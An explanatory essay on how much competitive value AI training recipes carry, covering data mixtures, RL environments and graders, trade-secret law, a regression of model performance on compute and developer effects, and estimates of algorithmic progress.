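# How Much Competitive Value Do the Details of AI Training Recipes Carry?

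## What is a training recipe, and when is a part of it worth hiding?

A training recipe is the set of choices by which an AI developer turns computing power and raw data into a working model. It includes the data, the design of the network, the numerical settings of the training run, the order of the training stages and, in current models, the tasks the model practises on and the rules for scoring its attempts. Most leading developers keep much of this secret and cite trade secrecy as a reason to limit what regulators, auditors and inspectors may see. The strength of that reason depends on the part of the recipe and what a rival could do with it.

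### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and, after each portion, adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next token a little better. The Chinese company Xiaomi pretrained its largest model, which has about a trillion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026, *MiMo-V2.6*).

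Much of the craft at this stage goes into the data mixture, meaning the proportions, order and filtering of the sources. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI chose the mixture for a fully open model, one whose developer publishes the data, code and recipe along with the weights. The team first removed duplicate web pages, which cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and sorted the rest by topic and quality into 480 bins. To decide how much of each topic to use, they trained many tiny models, each on a different random mixture, fitted a regression that predicts test performance from the proportions, and searched for the proportions with the best predicted performance. The resulting mixture had a far larger share of science and software text than the web does. When the team tried it on models of a billion parameters,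 results got worse on only 13 of 54 tasks.

The architecture is the design of the network. For example, three of every four layers in Olmo 3 can draw only on the previous 4,096 tokens instead of all earlier ones, which limits the computation needed for long documents. Hyperparameters are numerical settings the developer sets before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how much text goes into each update). For the smaller Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and batches of 4 million tokens. They doubled both for the larger one.

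A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. The later training stages, which *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes as increasingly elaborate, are meant to fix that, and their choice and order are part of the recipe. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists the whole sequence for a fully open model of 16 billion parameters. After pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens came mid-training, a much shorter continuation on material rich in mathematics and reasoning, and then an extension to longer documents. The model then learned to imitate about 2.9 million worked examples in supervised fine-tuning, and learned from 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer in preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning came last. Xiaomi, by contrast, gave its model only a short round of supervised fine-tuning before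 a very large round of reinforcement learning. The data mixture can also change as training proceeds. During ZGCM-1's mid-training, agentic data (examples of multi-step work with tools) rose from 1.50% to 3.30% of the mixture (*ZGCM-1*, 2026).

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the developer updates it towards the attempts that scored well. The RL environment is the simulated setting, with its tools and tasks, in which the model makes its attempts. The grader is the program or model that scores them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Xiaomi uses a more elaborate grader, a model that compares rival solutions to the same problem,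 so two programs that both pass the tests can still earn different scores. This grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of RL for its largest model.

Developers call RL agentic when the tasks take many steps and the model acts through tools. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of software repairs in which the model must read logs, run tests, edit files and submit a patch.

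Finally, reward design is the set of rules that turn scores into the training signal. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), who work at Surge AI, a company that sells training tasks, give their full rule in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. The reward is the fraction of requested checks that the model's code passes, but it drops to zero if the code breaks any test of existing behaviour. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 old tests earns nothing. One of the coding environments in *Maco-RL* (2026) uses a stricter rule, with a reward of 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise.

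The usual algorithms train a model by comparing several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward. With an all-or-nothing reward and eight attempts that each succeed with probability q, this happens with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 43% when q is 0.1 and 66% when q is 0.05. Partial credit still ranks the failures, so the model can learn from more of the hard tasks.

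### What a copy of the recipe would leave out

The weights are the product of the recipe. Anyone who has them can run the model immediately without knowing how it was made, while someone who has only the recipe still has to pay for the training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, usually without the data or the full recipe. This still reveals part of the recipe, since nobody can run a network without knowing its architecture.

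Computing power is also separate from the recipe. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that making their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Xiaomi's model is much larger. A better recipe gets more performance from the same chips. Researchers call the product of computing power and the recipe's efficiency "effective compute," and have tried to measure how much each factor contributes to performance.

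Engineers also have tacit know-how, skill that they have mostly never written down. Ettinger and colleagues concede that the theory of RL is underdeveloped, so they had to find good settings for each model by trial and error. A document can record the learning rate that worked best, but it conveys little about which rates looked worth trying or when to give up on a run that has gone wrong. American law draws a similar distinction. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the instruction treats the employee's personal skills separately.

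### Usefulness and secrecy value

A detail of the recipe can be very useful to its owner even if keeping it secret brings almost no advantage. For example, a developer that stopped removing duplicates from its web data would train a worse model for the same money. But researchers had published the evidence for removing duplicates by 2022, so a rival would gain nothing by learning that a competitor does it.

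The value of keeping a detail secret is roughly the monthly advantage a rival would gain from it multiplied by the lead time, which is how long the rival would otherwise take to get the detail or an equivalent. Suppose a method would save a rival $1 million a month. Secrecy is worth at most $2 million if the rival would find the method unaided in two months, and at most $18 million if it would take eighteen months, even though the method is equally useful to its owner in both cases.

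Both factors vary a good deal from one detail to the next. A learning rate suits a particular network and batch size, so it is of little use to a rival with a different network. Other details are hard to find but easy to copy. Liu and colleagues found that preference optimisation made their model worse, although the same procedure had worked on a model with a simpler design. Their network, like many current ones, sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks, or experts, and a balancing mechanism spreads the load among them. Preference optimisation changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on and 5% with it off, and turning it off also stopped the model from getting worse. It took controlled experiments to find this, but it can be explained in a sentence. Before publication, a rival with the same problem would have benefited from knowing it, though only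 until its own engineers thought to look in the same place.

The market for RL environments offers some evidence that buyers put separate prices on using something and on keeping it from competitors. Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, though the environment works equally well under either. Some of the premium compensates the seller for customers it turns away, so the ratio overstates what buyers pay for secrecy. Some developers also build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. In that case, they are hiding what they are working on more than a technique.

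Multiplying a detail's advantage by how long it lasts gives a rough measure of its value, but the result is too low when a lead helps a company get further ahead. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reports that OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT's users to refine its next model, and suggests that early release may have given the company a benefit that rivals would struggle to match. A detail that provides a few months' lead at the right moment could therefore be worth more than the advantage it gives during those months.

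### The legal definition

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), at 18 U.S.C. 1839, also ties a trade secret's value to other people's ignorance of it. Almost any business or technical information can qualify if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has "independent economic value", present or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not easily find it out by proper means. Usefulness alone is therefore not enough. Until 2016 the comparison was with "the public". Congress then replaced those words with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information, which points the test at competitors. The same section makes reverse engineering and independent derivation lawful ways to learn a secret, so the law does not protect the owner against a rival who works it out.

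The statute, however, doesn't require a secret to be worth much or to last long. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a lawyer's commentary, maintains that the weights of leading models and the proprietary methods behind them "comfortably satisfy" the statute's definition of a trade secret. That is plausible for many methods, but it leaves open how much they are worth. It is also unsettled which kinds of copying are lawful. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and a rival can do this through the public service without ever seeing the recipe. Tishler knows of no published decision on whether that counts as reverse engineering or as misappropriation.

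### How much, and to whom

A developer that agrees to disclose its data mixture might publish anything from a one-sentence description to several trillion tokens of data. Four levels of detail are worth distinguishing, and published reports include an example of each.

| Level of detail | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | The kinds of data or method | *MiMo-V2.6*: text from the public web, books, academic papers, code and science |
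| Summary | Broad proportions or an outline | *ZGCM-1*: the percentage of each kind of data in each stage of mid-training |
| Full specification | Every source and setting, enough to repeat the work | Liu and colleagues: named datasets, learning rate and batch size, stage by stage |
| Actual files | The data, code or environments themselves | Ettinger and colleagues: the very tokens on which they trained Olmo 3 |

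How much the levels differ depends on the element. For a hyperparameter, the last two are nearly the same, because there is only a number to hand over. For an environment, they are very different. "A copy of Slack with office tasks" is easy to write down, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a high-quality replica at around $300,000.

The audience matters as much as the level of detail. Disclosure to the public reaches every rival at once, and what has become generally known is no longer a trade secret. A regulator receives the material as a government body and may store it and circulate it among its staff. An inspector examines it under a duty of confidence, perhaps on the developer's own premises. Under the U.S. Code, a person who learns a secret in circumstances that create a duty to keep it, and then discloses it without consent, commits misappropriation, so an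 owner can show a trade secret to an inspector without giving up its protection. With regulators and inspectors, a rival learns something only if the material leaks, so the expected loss is the secrecy value multiplied by the chance of a leak. Calling "the recipe" confidential obscures these differences, since an objection to publishing the files of an RL environment is not by itself a reason to refuse an inspector a summary of the data mixture.

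Developers did not always withhold this much. According to Kahn, OpenAI began with a commitment to transparency but had been moving away from it for years when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) disclosed that the model had learned from public and licensed data and then from human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that competition was the main reason for the time being. His argument was about lead time, since the company did not want rivals to replicate its achievement quickly. OpenAI did plan to give selected third parties further details that it kept from the public. Such withholding has since become common. Liu and colleagues describe the data and methods behind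 GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as opaque, and most open-weight releases as only partly documented. Developers still differ over which parts they withhold. Xiaomi, for example, describes its pretraining data only by category and token count, but it has published its RL framework and a set of environments with their graders.

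## How much of a model's performance comes from the recipe rather than from computing power?

A leaked recipe could save a rival a great deal of money if recipes explained most of the differences between models, but it would do little good if computing power explained nearly all of them, since the rival would still lack the chips. The ideal experiment would give several developers the same chips and compare their models. Nobody has run it, so researchers have to infer the answer from the models that companies have released.

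### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the most direct attempt to answer this question in their paper *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* The three MIT researchers collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from Hugging Face's leaderboard of open-weight models. They estimated each model's training compute as six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses.

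A percentage cannot rise above 100, so the regression works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 80% has log-odds of about 1.4. The equation is:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect is the improvement all developers shared from one stretch of time to the next, for instance because someone published a better method. The developer effect is the consistent advantage of one company's models over those of a group of small developers, after accounting for compute and release date. The remainder includes anything specific to a single model.

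With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which raises a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. The same coefficient converts a developer effect into an equivalent amount of compute. DeepSeek's effect is 0.28 log-odds. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.36, and 10 to the power 0.36 is 2.3, so a small developer would need 2.3 times DeepSeek's compute to get the same score. With DeepSeek's advantage, a small developer's model that scores 50% would score about 57%. Microsoft's advantage is equivalent to 60.5 times the compute and would raise the same model's score to about 80%.

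| Developer | Developer effect in log-odds (standard error) | Equivalent multiple of compute | Score of a model that would otherwise get 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 | 57% |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6.2 | 65% |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 8.7 | 68% |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10.5 | 69% |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13.4 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5 | 80% |
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 | 80% |

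All ten major developers in the study have higher estimated efficiency than the small ones, and the difference is statistically clear for all but DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The range within two standard errors of OpenAI's estimate runs from a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to several hundred times it. The regression is therefore good evidence that developers differ, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is for the American companies that guard their recipes most closely.

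Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and developer effects account for 14%. The remainder is the largest share, at 47%. Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same company differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into score, even after adjusting for release date. A model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. That gap is larger than eight of the ten developer effects, although a company's engineers presumably have the same secrets for both models. Some of the gap must come from deliberate specialisation, but some is probably trial and error that neither the company nor a rival with its stolen recipe could count on repeating.

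### The best models and the cheapest ones

Recipes matter least for the best models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, and the score rose by 2.5 log-odds. The growth in compute alone would have raised it by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects added only 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size. Scale explained 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's.

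The results differ for models that need less compute. The compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold between Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Developer effects contributed 0.8 log-odds and shared progress 0.7, which together made up for the 1.4 lost by using less compute. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. They conclude that proprietary technique does more to reduce the compute small models need than to keep any company in the lead.

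Recipes are still valuable to the leading companies, because they can decide who is ahead at a given moment even if scale explains most of the progress over time. The 5,000-fold growth in compute took about two years, and every leading company was buying more chips during that time. At any one moment, a company's closest competitors have budgets much nearer to its own. Between two such companies, a 2.3-fold advantage from the recipe lets one reach the same score with 43% of the chips, which saves $57 million on a $100 million training run.

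### How far to trust the estimate

The study uses data up to March 2025 and leaves out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data did not capture the compute they use to do so. Including them made progress among the best models less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. More recently, the balance may have shifted further away from scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and attributes this mainly to better data.

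Compute is also hard to count. Mertens and colleagues had only the number of pretraining tokens for most models, so later stages such as RL and the failed experiments before the final run mostly go uncounted. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, and the compute figure used for it is a website's estimate. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the contribution of scale would drop from 2.9 log-odds to about 2.1, and the model would no longer look so inefficient. To check whether such estimates affected the result, the researchers removed all 16 models whose compute figures came from that website. That left DeepSeek V3 as the best model at the end of the period, at 73.2%. Scale accounts for about 1.5 of the 1.8 log-odds between Llama 2 and DeepSeek V3, so the main finding still holds.

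The developer effects are less reliable. One reason is distillation, which lets a model gain abilities from another model's training. By the study's own formula, the compute figure for Minitron, a model with 4 billion parameters, corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens, far too few to train a competent model from scratch. Nvidia had pruned a larger model and trained the smaller network to imitate it, and the study's figure leaves out the larger model's compute. Part of Microsoft's large effect probably has a similar cause. Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi series as an example of how much synthetic data, which is text written by other models, can reduce the compute a model needs.

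A developer can also raise its apparent efficiency by tuning its models to the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread between models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, which they take as a sign that some developers had targeted mathematics. Nvidia ranks first in the full sample but last among the larger models of the ten major developers, more than two log-odds behind every other company, so its first place does not reflect a general advantage in technique.

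The sample is less varied than it looks, because 770 of the models on the leaderboard derive from just 211 base models. Many of the "other developers" must therefore have adapted someone else's model.

MMLU-Pro scores have a ceiling, which affects how big an advantage looks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer with a fixed budget eventually closes the gap with one whose budget keeps growing, provided both benefit from shared progress in chips and algorithms. On measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may last. The regression uses log-odds, which have no ceiling, but customers see scores. A 2.3-fold advantage takes a model from 90% to about 92%, which looks trivial but removes nearly a quarter of the errors.

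Finally, the term "secret sauce" overstates how much of the developer effect comes from secrets. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence as possible sources, and an inspector could not copy engineering excellence. The two largest effects belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, which released the weights of many of their models in the study.

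Mertens and colleagues suggest that because efficiency gains are partly proprietary, technology may spread more slowly than people often assume and firms may earn lasting profits from it, which favours the case for secrecy. This is plausible, because large differences between companies would be odd if everyone learned everything at once. But the regression gives each developer a single effect for the whole two and a half years, so it can't show how quickly an advantage fades. A company that invented three excellent methods and lost each to its rivals within four months could have the same developer effect as one that kept a single method throughout.

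### The argument that secrets are worth a larger cluster

The regression covers past data, but the most forceful argument for secrecy concerns methods that nobody had yet invented. In "Lock Down the Labs," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that stealing the leading American companies' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He claimed that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as more compute does, roughly a factor of 3 each year. Until about 2022, he wrote, researchers published nearly everything, so anyone with enough money could build a good model. Since then the leading companies had stopped publishing, and nearly all frontier progress was happening inside them. He expected American companies to pull years ahead unless their secrets leaked,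 with an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times the compute.

He compared this with export controls on chips. The United States, he said, was willing to impose large costs on its own investors to make compute perhaps three times more expensive for Chinese developers, but let algorithmic secrets worth a factor of 3 leak "all over the place".

He also argued that more compute could not make up for some missing methods. Developers were running out of text to train on, and he thought that once they did, a larger cluster would not produce a better model. They would need new methods such as RL and synthetic data, and he expected a country without those methods to be stuck however many chips it had. People at quantitative trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's edge, and he believed that many key AI secrets could be passed on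 just as easily.

Much of this has held up. Reasoning models arrived a few months later and depended heavily on RL. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the change was equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute, though with much higher running costs. The prediction of growing separation has held up less well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant lag.

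The advantage from a better recipe depends on how long the lead lasts. At half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage requires a two-year lead and a hundredfold advantage requires four years, while a six-month lead gives less than a twofold advantage. Aschenbrenner's large numbers follow from his assumption that American companies would be years ahead if they could keep their secrets.

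Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, also want developers to protect their algorithms better, but their concern is that dangerous abilities will spread. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how developers can secure their algorithmic secrets and how governments could help, and they include the subject in their plans for an international halt to frontier AI development. A method might deserve protection on these grounds even if it gave its owner no commercial advantage, so concern about the spread of dangerous abilities is weak evidence of competitive value.

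### How fast recipes improve

Aschenbrenner's factor of 3 a year matches the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about that factor each year from 2012 to 2023. It measures performance by how well a model predicts text, and its estimate leaves out everything after pretraining. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and got higher estimates, which they describe as broadly consistent with earlier work.

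MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much larger figure. For a series of ability levels between 2023 and 2025, such as 30 points on an index of ten benchmarks, it identifies the first model to reach each level and the later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. It then measures how steeply the compute fell. The median rate was 16 times a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was nearly 60.

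These numbers measure catch-up progress, which is how fast followers can match what a leader has already done. That speed includes help from the leader, such as training on its outputs. It does not determine the rate of progress at the frontier, which is how much the best model improves from better methods at a given amount of compute.

The MIRI estimates are also fragile. The compute needed to reach one performance level fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year, because xAI's Grok 3 reached it first with an enormous amount of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Leaving out Grok 3 cuts the rate to roughly 3,000 a year, which is still implausibly steep. In the comments on the full post, a critic suspected that a couple of wasteful models were driving the results. The author removed them, which lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and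 left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still objected that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and that later benchmarks are more likely to have leaked into training data. The author expects a rate of about 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

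*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that similar estimates may measure different things. The post compares the estimate of a threefold yearly gain in pretraining with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a threefold estimate based on the price of running open models. The last reflects the cost of using a model rather than making it, and the post argues that the other two are misleading for different reasons.

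The rate at which recipes improve determines how much extra compute a lead in methods equals. If recipes improve by a factor of g each year, a developer whose methods are t years ahead has an advantage equivalent to g^t times as much compute.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | Value of a three-month lead | Value of a six-month lead | Lead needed for a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
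| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.3× | 1.7× | 25 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.8× | 3.2× | 12 months |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.0× | 4.0× | 10 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8× | 7.7× | 7 months |

The last two rows overstate what secrecy protects. If followers cut the compute they need 16-fold in a year, they do so without seeing the leader's recipe, through their own research, published work and distillation. Faster catch-up makes each month of lead worth more compute, but it also suggests that the lead will be short.

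### Gains that need a large cluster

The table also assumes that a better method helps everyone by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training small networks. First they changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network keeps track of word order, and measured the compute saved. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped, so the combined improvement over an LSTM, the standard kind of network before today's transformers, was 7.9 times rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual gains. A rival who stole a list of ten tricks should therefore expect much less than the product of the ten separate gains, especially if it already uses some of them.

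They then varied the amount of compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the compute used for large models in 2023 and estimated an advantage of 352 times. Splitting compute more evenly between a bigger network and more data gave a further 3.7 times, a gain that also grows with compute. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for. The other changes they included gave a combined gain of 2.6 times.

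Both big changes are in published papers, which weakens the idea that secret refinements drive progress. The value of a recipe also depends on who steals it, because a method that helps only at enormous scale is worth little to a company with a small cluster. The measured rate of progress depends on the starting point as well. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger transformers that send tokens to specialised sub-networks. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Any serious rival today already has the transformer, so rates that start from 2012 probably exaggerate what it would learn from a leak.

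But their experiments were small, with networks of at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusion depends on extending a trend across five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers also did no experiments on training data, which may be where most of the gains are. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared five years of improvements in network designs and optimisers with five years of improvements in web text. On what they call a naive interpretation of their results, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data engineering. If so, the valuable part of a recipe is more likely to be its data sources and filters than its network design or optimiser.

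In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that a developer with much less compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways of closing a gap of that size. The first is to invent better methods faster, but that also takes compute. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, and richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers.

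The second route is to copy, which secrecy is supposed to prevent. Epoch AI doubts that copying would be enough even if it were instant. A developer that learned all of a rival's methods on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them, while the rival kept advancing. Rich companies also copy poorer ones by reading their papers and hiring their staff. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply take what works from others.

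The third is to train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI rates this the most promising and guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. The author acknowledges that the evidence is thin and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the answer.

This argument concerns rivals with a tenth of the compute and has little bearing on rivals with the same amount. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have very large clusters and can use methods that help only at scale. None has a tenfold deficit to make up, so a twofold or threefold efficiency gain could put one ahead of the others for as long as only that company had it. A frontier recipe therefore has the most competitive value for the few companies best able to find the same method themselves.

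## How much do data mixtures, architectures and hyperparameters give away?

Two companies with equally large clusters can each run the experiments behind the other's recipe. The value of a leak to either company therefore depends on how much those experiments cost and how much their results improve a model. Published work gives fairly good estimates of both for data mixtures, architectures and hyperparameters, though mostly from models far smaller than the leading ones.

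### How developers choose a data mixture

The Allen Institute for AI chose Olmo 3's mixture by training tiny models on random mixtures and using a regression to predict the best one. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search in more detail. The developer divides its text into domains, such as science pages, Python code or academic papers, and varies their proportions across the small models. Models this small would score close to chance on an ordinary exam, so the developer measures bits per byte, which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The developer then fits a separate equation for each of dozens of tasks and excludes from the final search any mixture that would repeat a scarce source too often.

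Searching for a good data mixture takes little computation. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained about five small models per domain, or around 120 models for the 24 topics of web text. Each model had 30 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the 120 models took about 0.006% of the computation for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model. The team ran three rounds of the search, and small models use chips less efficiently, but the total was probably still well under 1%.

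Trial models that are too small rank data mixtures less reliably. Chen and colleagues compared how small models and billion-parameter models ranked the same mixtures. Small models with at least 15 million parameters ranked them almost as the large ones did, with a rank correlation above 0.89, but with a million parameters the correlation fell to 0.73. *FastMix* (2026) nevertheless reports finding a good mixture in 1.3 chip-hours with a million-parameter trial model. It uses a different search, adjusting the proportions by gradient descent with a single small model, and it tested the mixture only on a billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens.

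Small trials also give misleading results about scarce data. Web pages about mathematics make up 2.6% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, or 152 billion tokens. The team had only 34 billion tokens of such pages, so the model trained on each page four or five times on average. A trial run of 3 billion tokens with the same share would need just 77 million and would hardly ever repeat a page, so it could not show that a model learns less from each repetition. According to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), this kind of difference is why the results of mixture experiments fail to hold at larger scale. Researchers are already publishing remedies, such as the formula in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which gives the best share of a scarce source from only the amount available and the compute budget.

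### What a better mixture is worth

Chen and colleagues measured the gain at fixed compute by training billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the natural distribution, in which each domain's share is proportional to its size. A model trained on an optimised mixture did 11.6% better across the test tasks. The best mixture matched the natural distribution's final performance in about a third of the training steps. If that saving were equivalent to tripling the compute, it would add about 0.38 log-odds according to the regression by Mertens and colleagues, enough to raise a score from 50% to 59%.

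That large gain is over the natural distribution, which no serious competitor trains on. A company that already optimises its mixture would gain only as much as the leaked mixture outperforms its own. The same experiments suggest that good mixtures perform similarly. Chen and colleagues changed the set of domains five times, as happens in real development, and compared a complete new search with two shortcuts that reused old proportions. The complete search improved on the natural distribution by about 12.2%, and the shortcuts by 12.0% and 11.6%, although one shortcut trained 74% fewer small models. Mixtures from companies with different data would probably differ more in performance, since these three came from one team working with one collection.

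A data mixture also reflects its developer's aims. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced their general set of tests with one that emphasised mathematics, code or question answering, their search produced different proportions for each. A rival that saw the proportions would learn what its competitor was trying to improve, which may be more useful than the numbers themselves.

The proportions of a data mixture also mean little without the filters. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group at Tsinghua University trained a model of 2 billion parameters for a few thousand dollars. To choose its data, the group continued training an existing small model on a sample from each candidate source and compared the results. It sorted one public collection of web text by quality score and took samples from several points in the ranking. The sample from the top came third among all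 the candidates, and the sample from a quarter of the way down came eleventh. A rival who learned from a leaked document that a mixture was "60% English web text" would not know which of these samples to use.

### Public sources and private data

Most of the raw sources are well known. About 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 14% from academic PDFs that the team collected itself. Nearly 7% is code from GitHub, and the rest is mathematical web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Any well-funded developer can get the same material, so hiding the names of such sources protects very little.

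How developers process their data is harder to see from outside. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and discarded about 85% of them before removing duplicates, using rules against spam, very short pages, repetitive text and languages other than English. They later repeated some of the best pages up to seven times. They published the rules and the code, so anyone can do the same, but closed developers may have better filters that outsiders don't know about.

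Synthetic data is probably the most valuable part of the data recipe that a short document could give away. Models wrote more than half of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture. To judge a candidate dataset, the team continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from it and 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then compared the result with a model trained only on web text. For mathematics alone, they considered 25 sources, made more than 80 such runs and kept five sources.

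One strong candidate was SwallowMath, a public dataset of mathematical web pages rewritten by a model. Its licence carried restrictions, so Ettinger and colleagues generated their own version by using the published prompt with a different model. The original had raised scores on a test of competition mathematics by 16.0 points, and the copy raised them by 18.5, though it was also larger. The same approach worked less well for code. With 5 billion tokens, the copy raised scores on a programming test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. With 12.5 billion tokens, the copy raised them by 13.5. Someone who knows the prompt and the starting text can therefore get much of the benefit without seeing the original dataset. A developer with an unpublished method like this has a good reason to hide it, at least until somebody publishes an equivalent.

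Licensed data and records of users' conversations are different, because a rival that learns about them still doesn't have them. It would have to negotiate its own licence for an archive, and it has no lawful way to get another company's user records. The competitive value is in the files, which can leak through a supplier or an employee but would not be included in a written description of the recipe.

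### What open weights reveal about the architecture

Outsiders routinely describe the architectures of open-weight models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models learn language, lists the designs of the models it examined. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has 32 layers, represents each token with 4,096 numbers and has 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another. The study also reports that Olmo 3 rescales some of the inputs to attention to keep the attention scores from growing too large, which makes training more stable.

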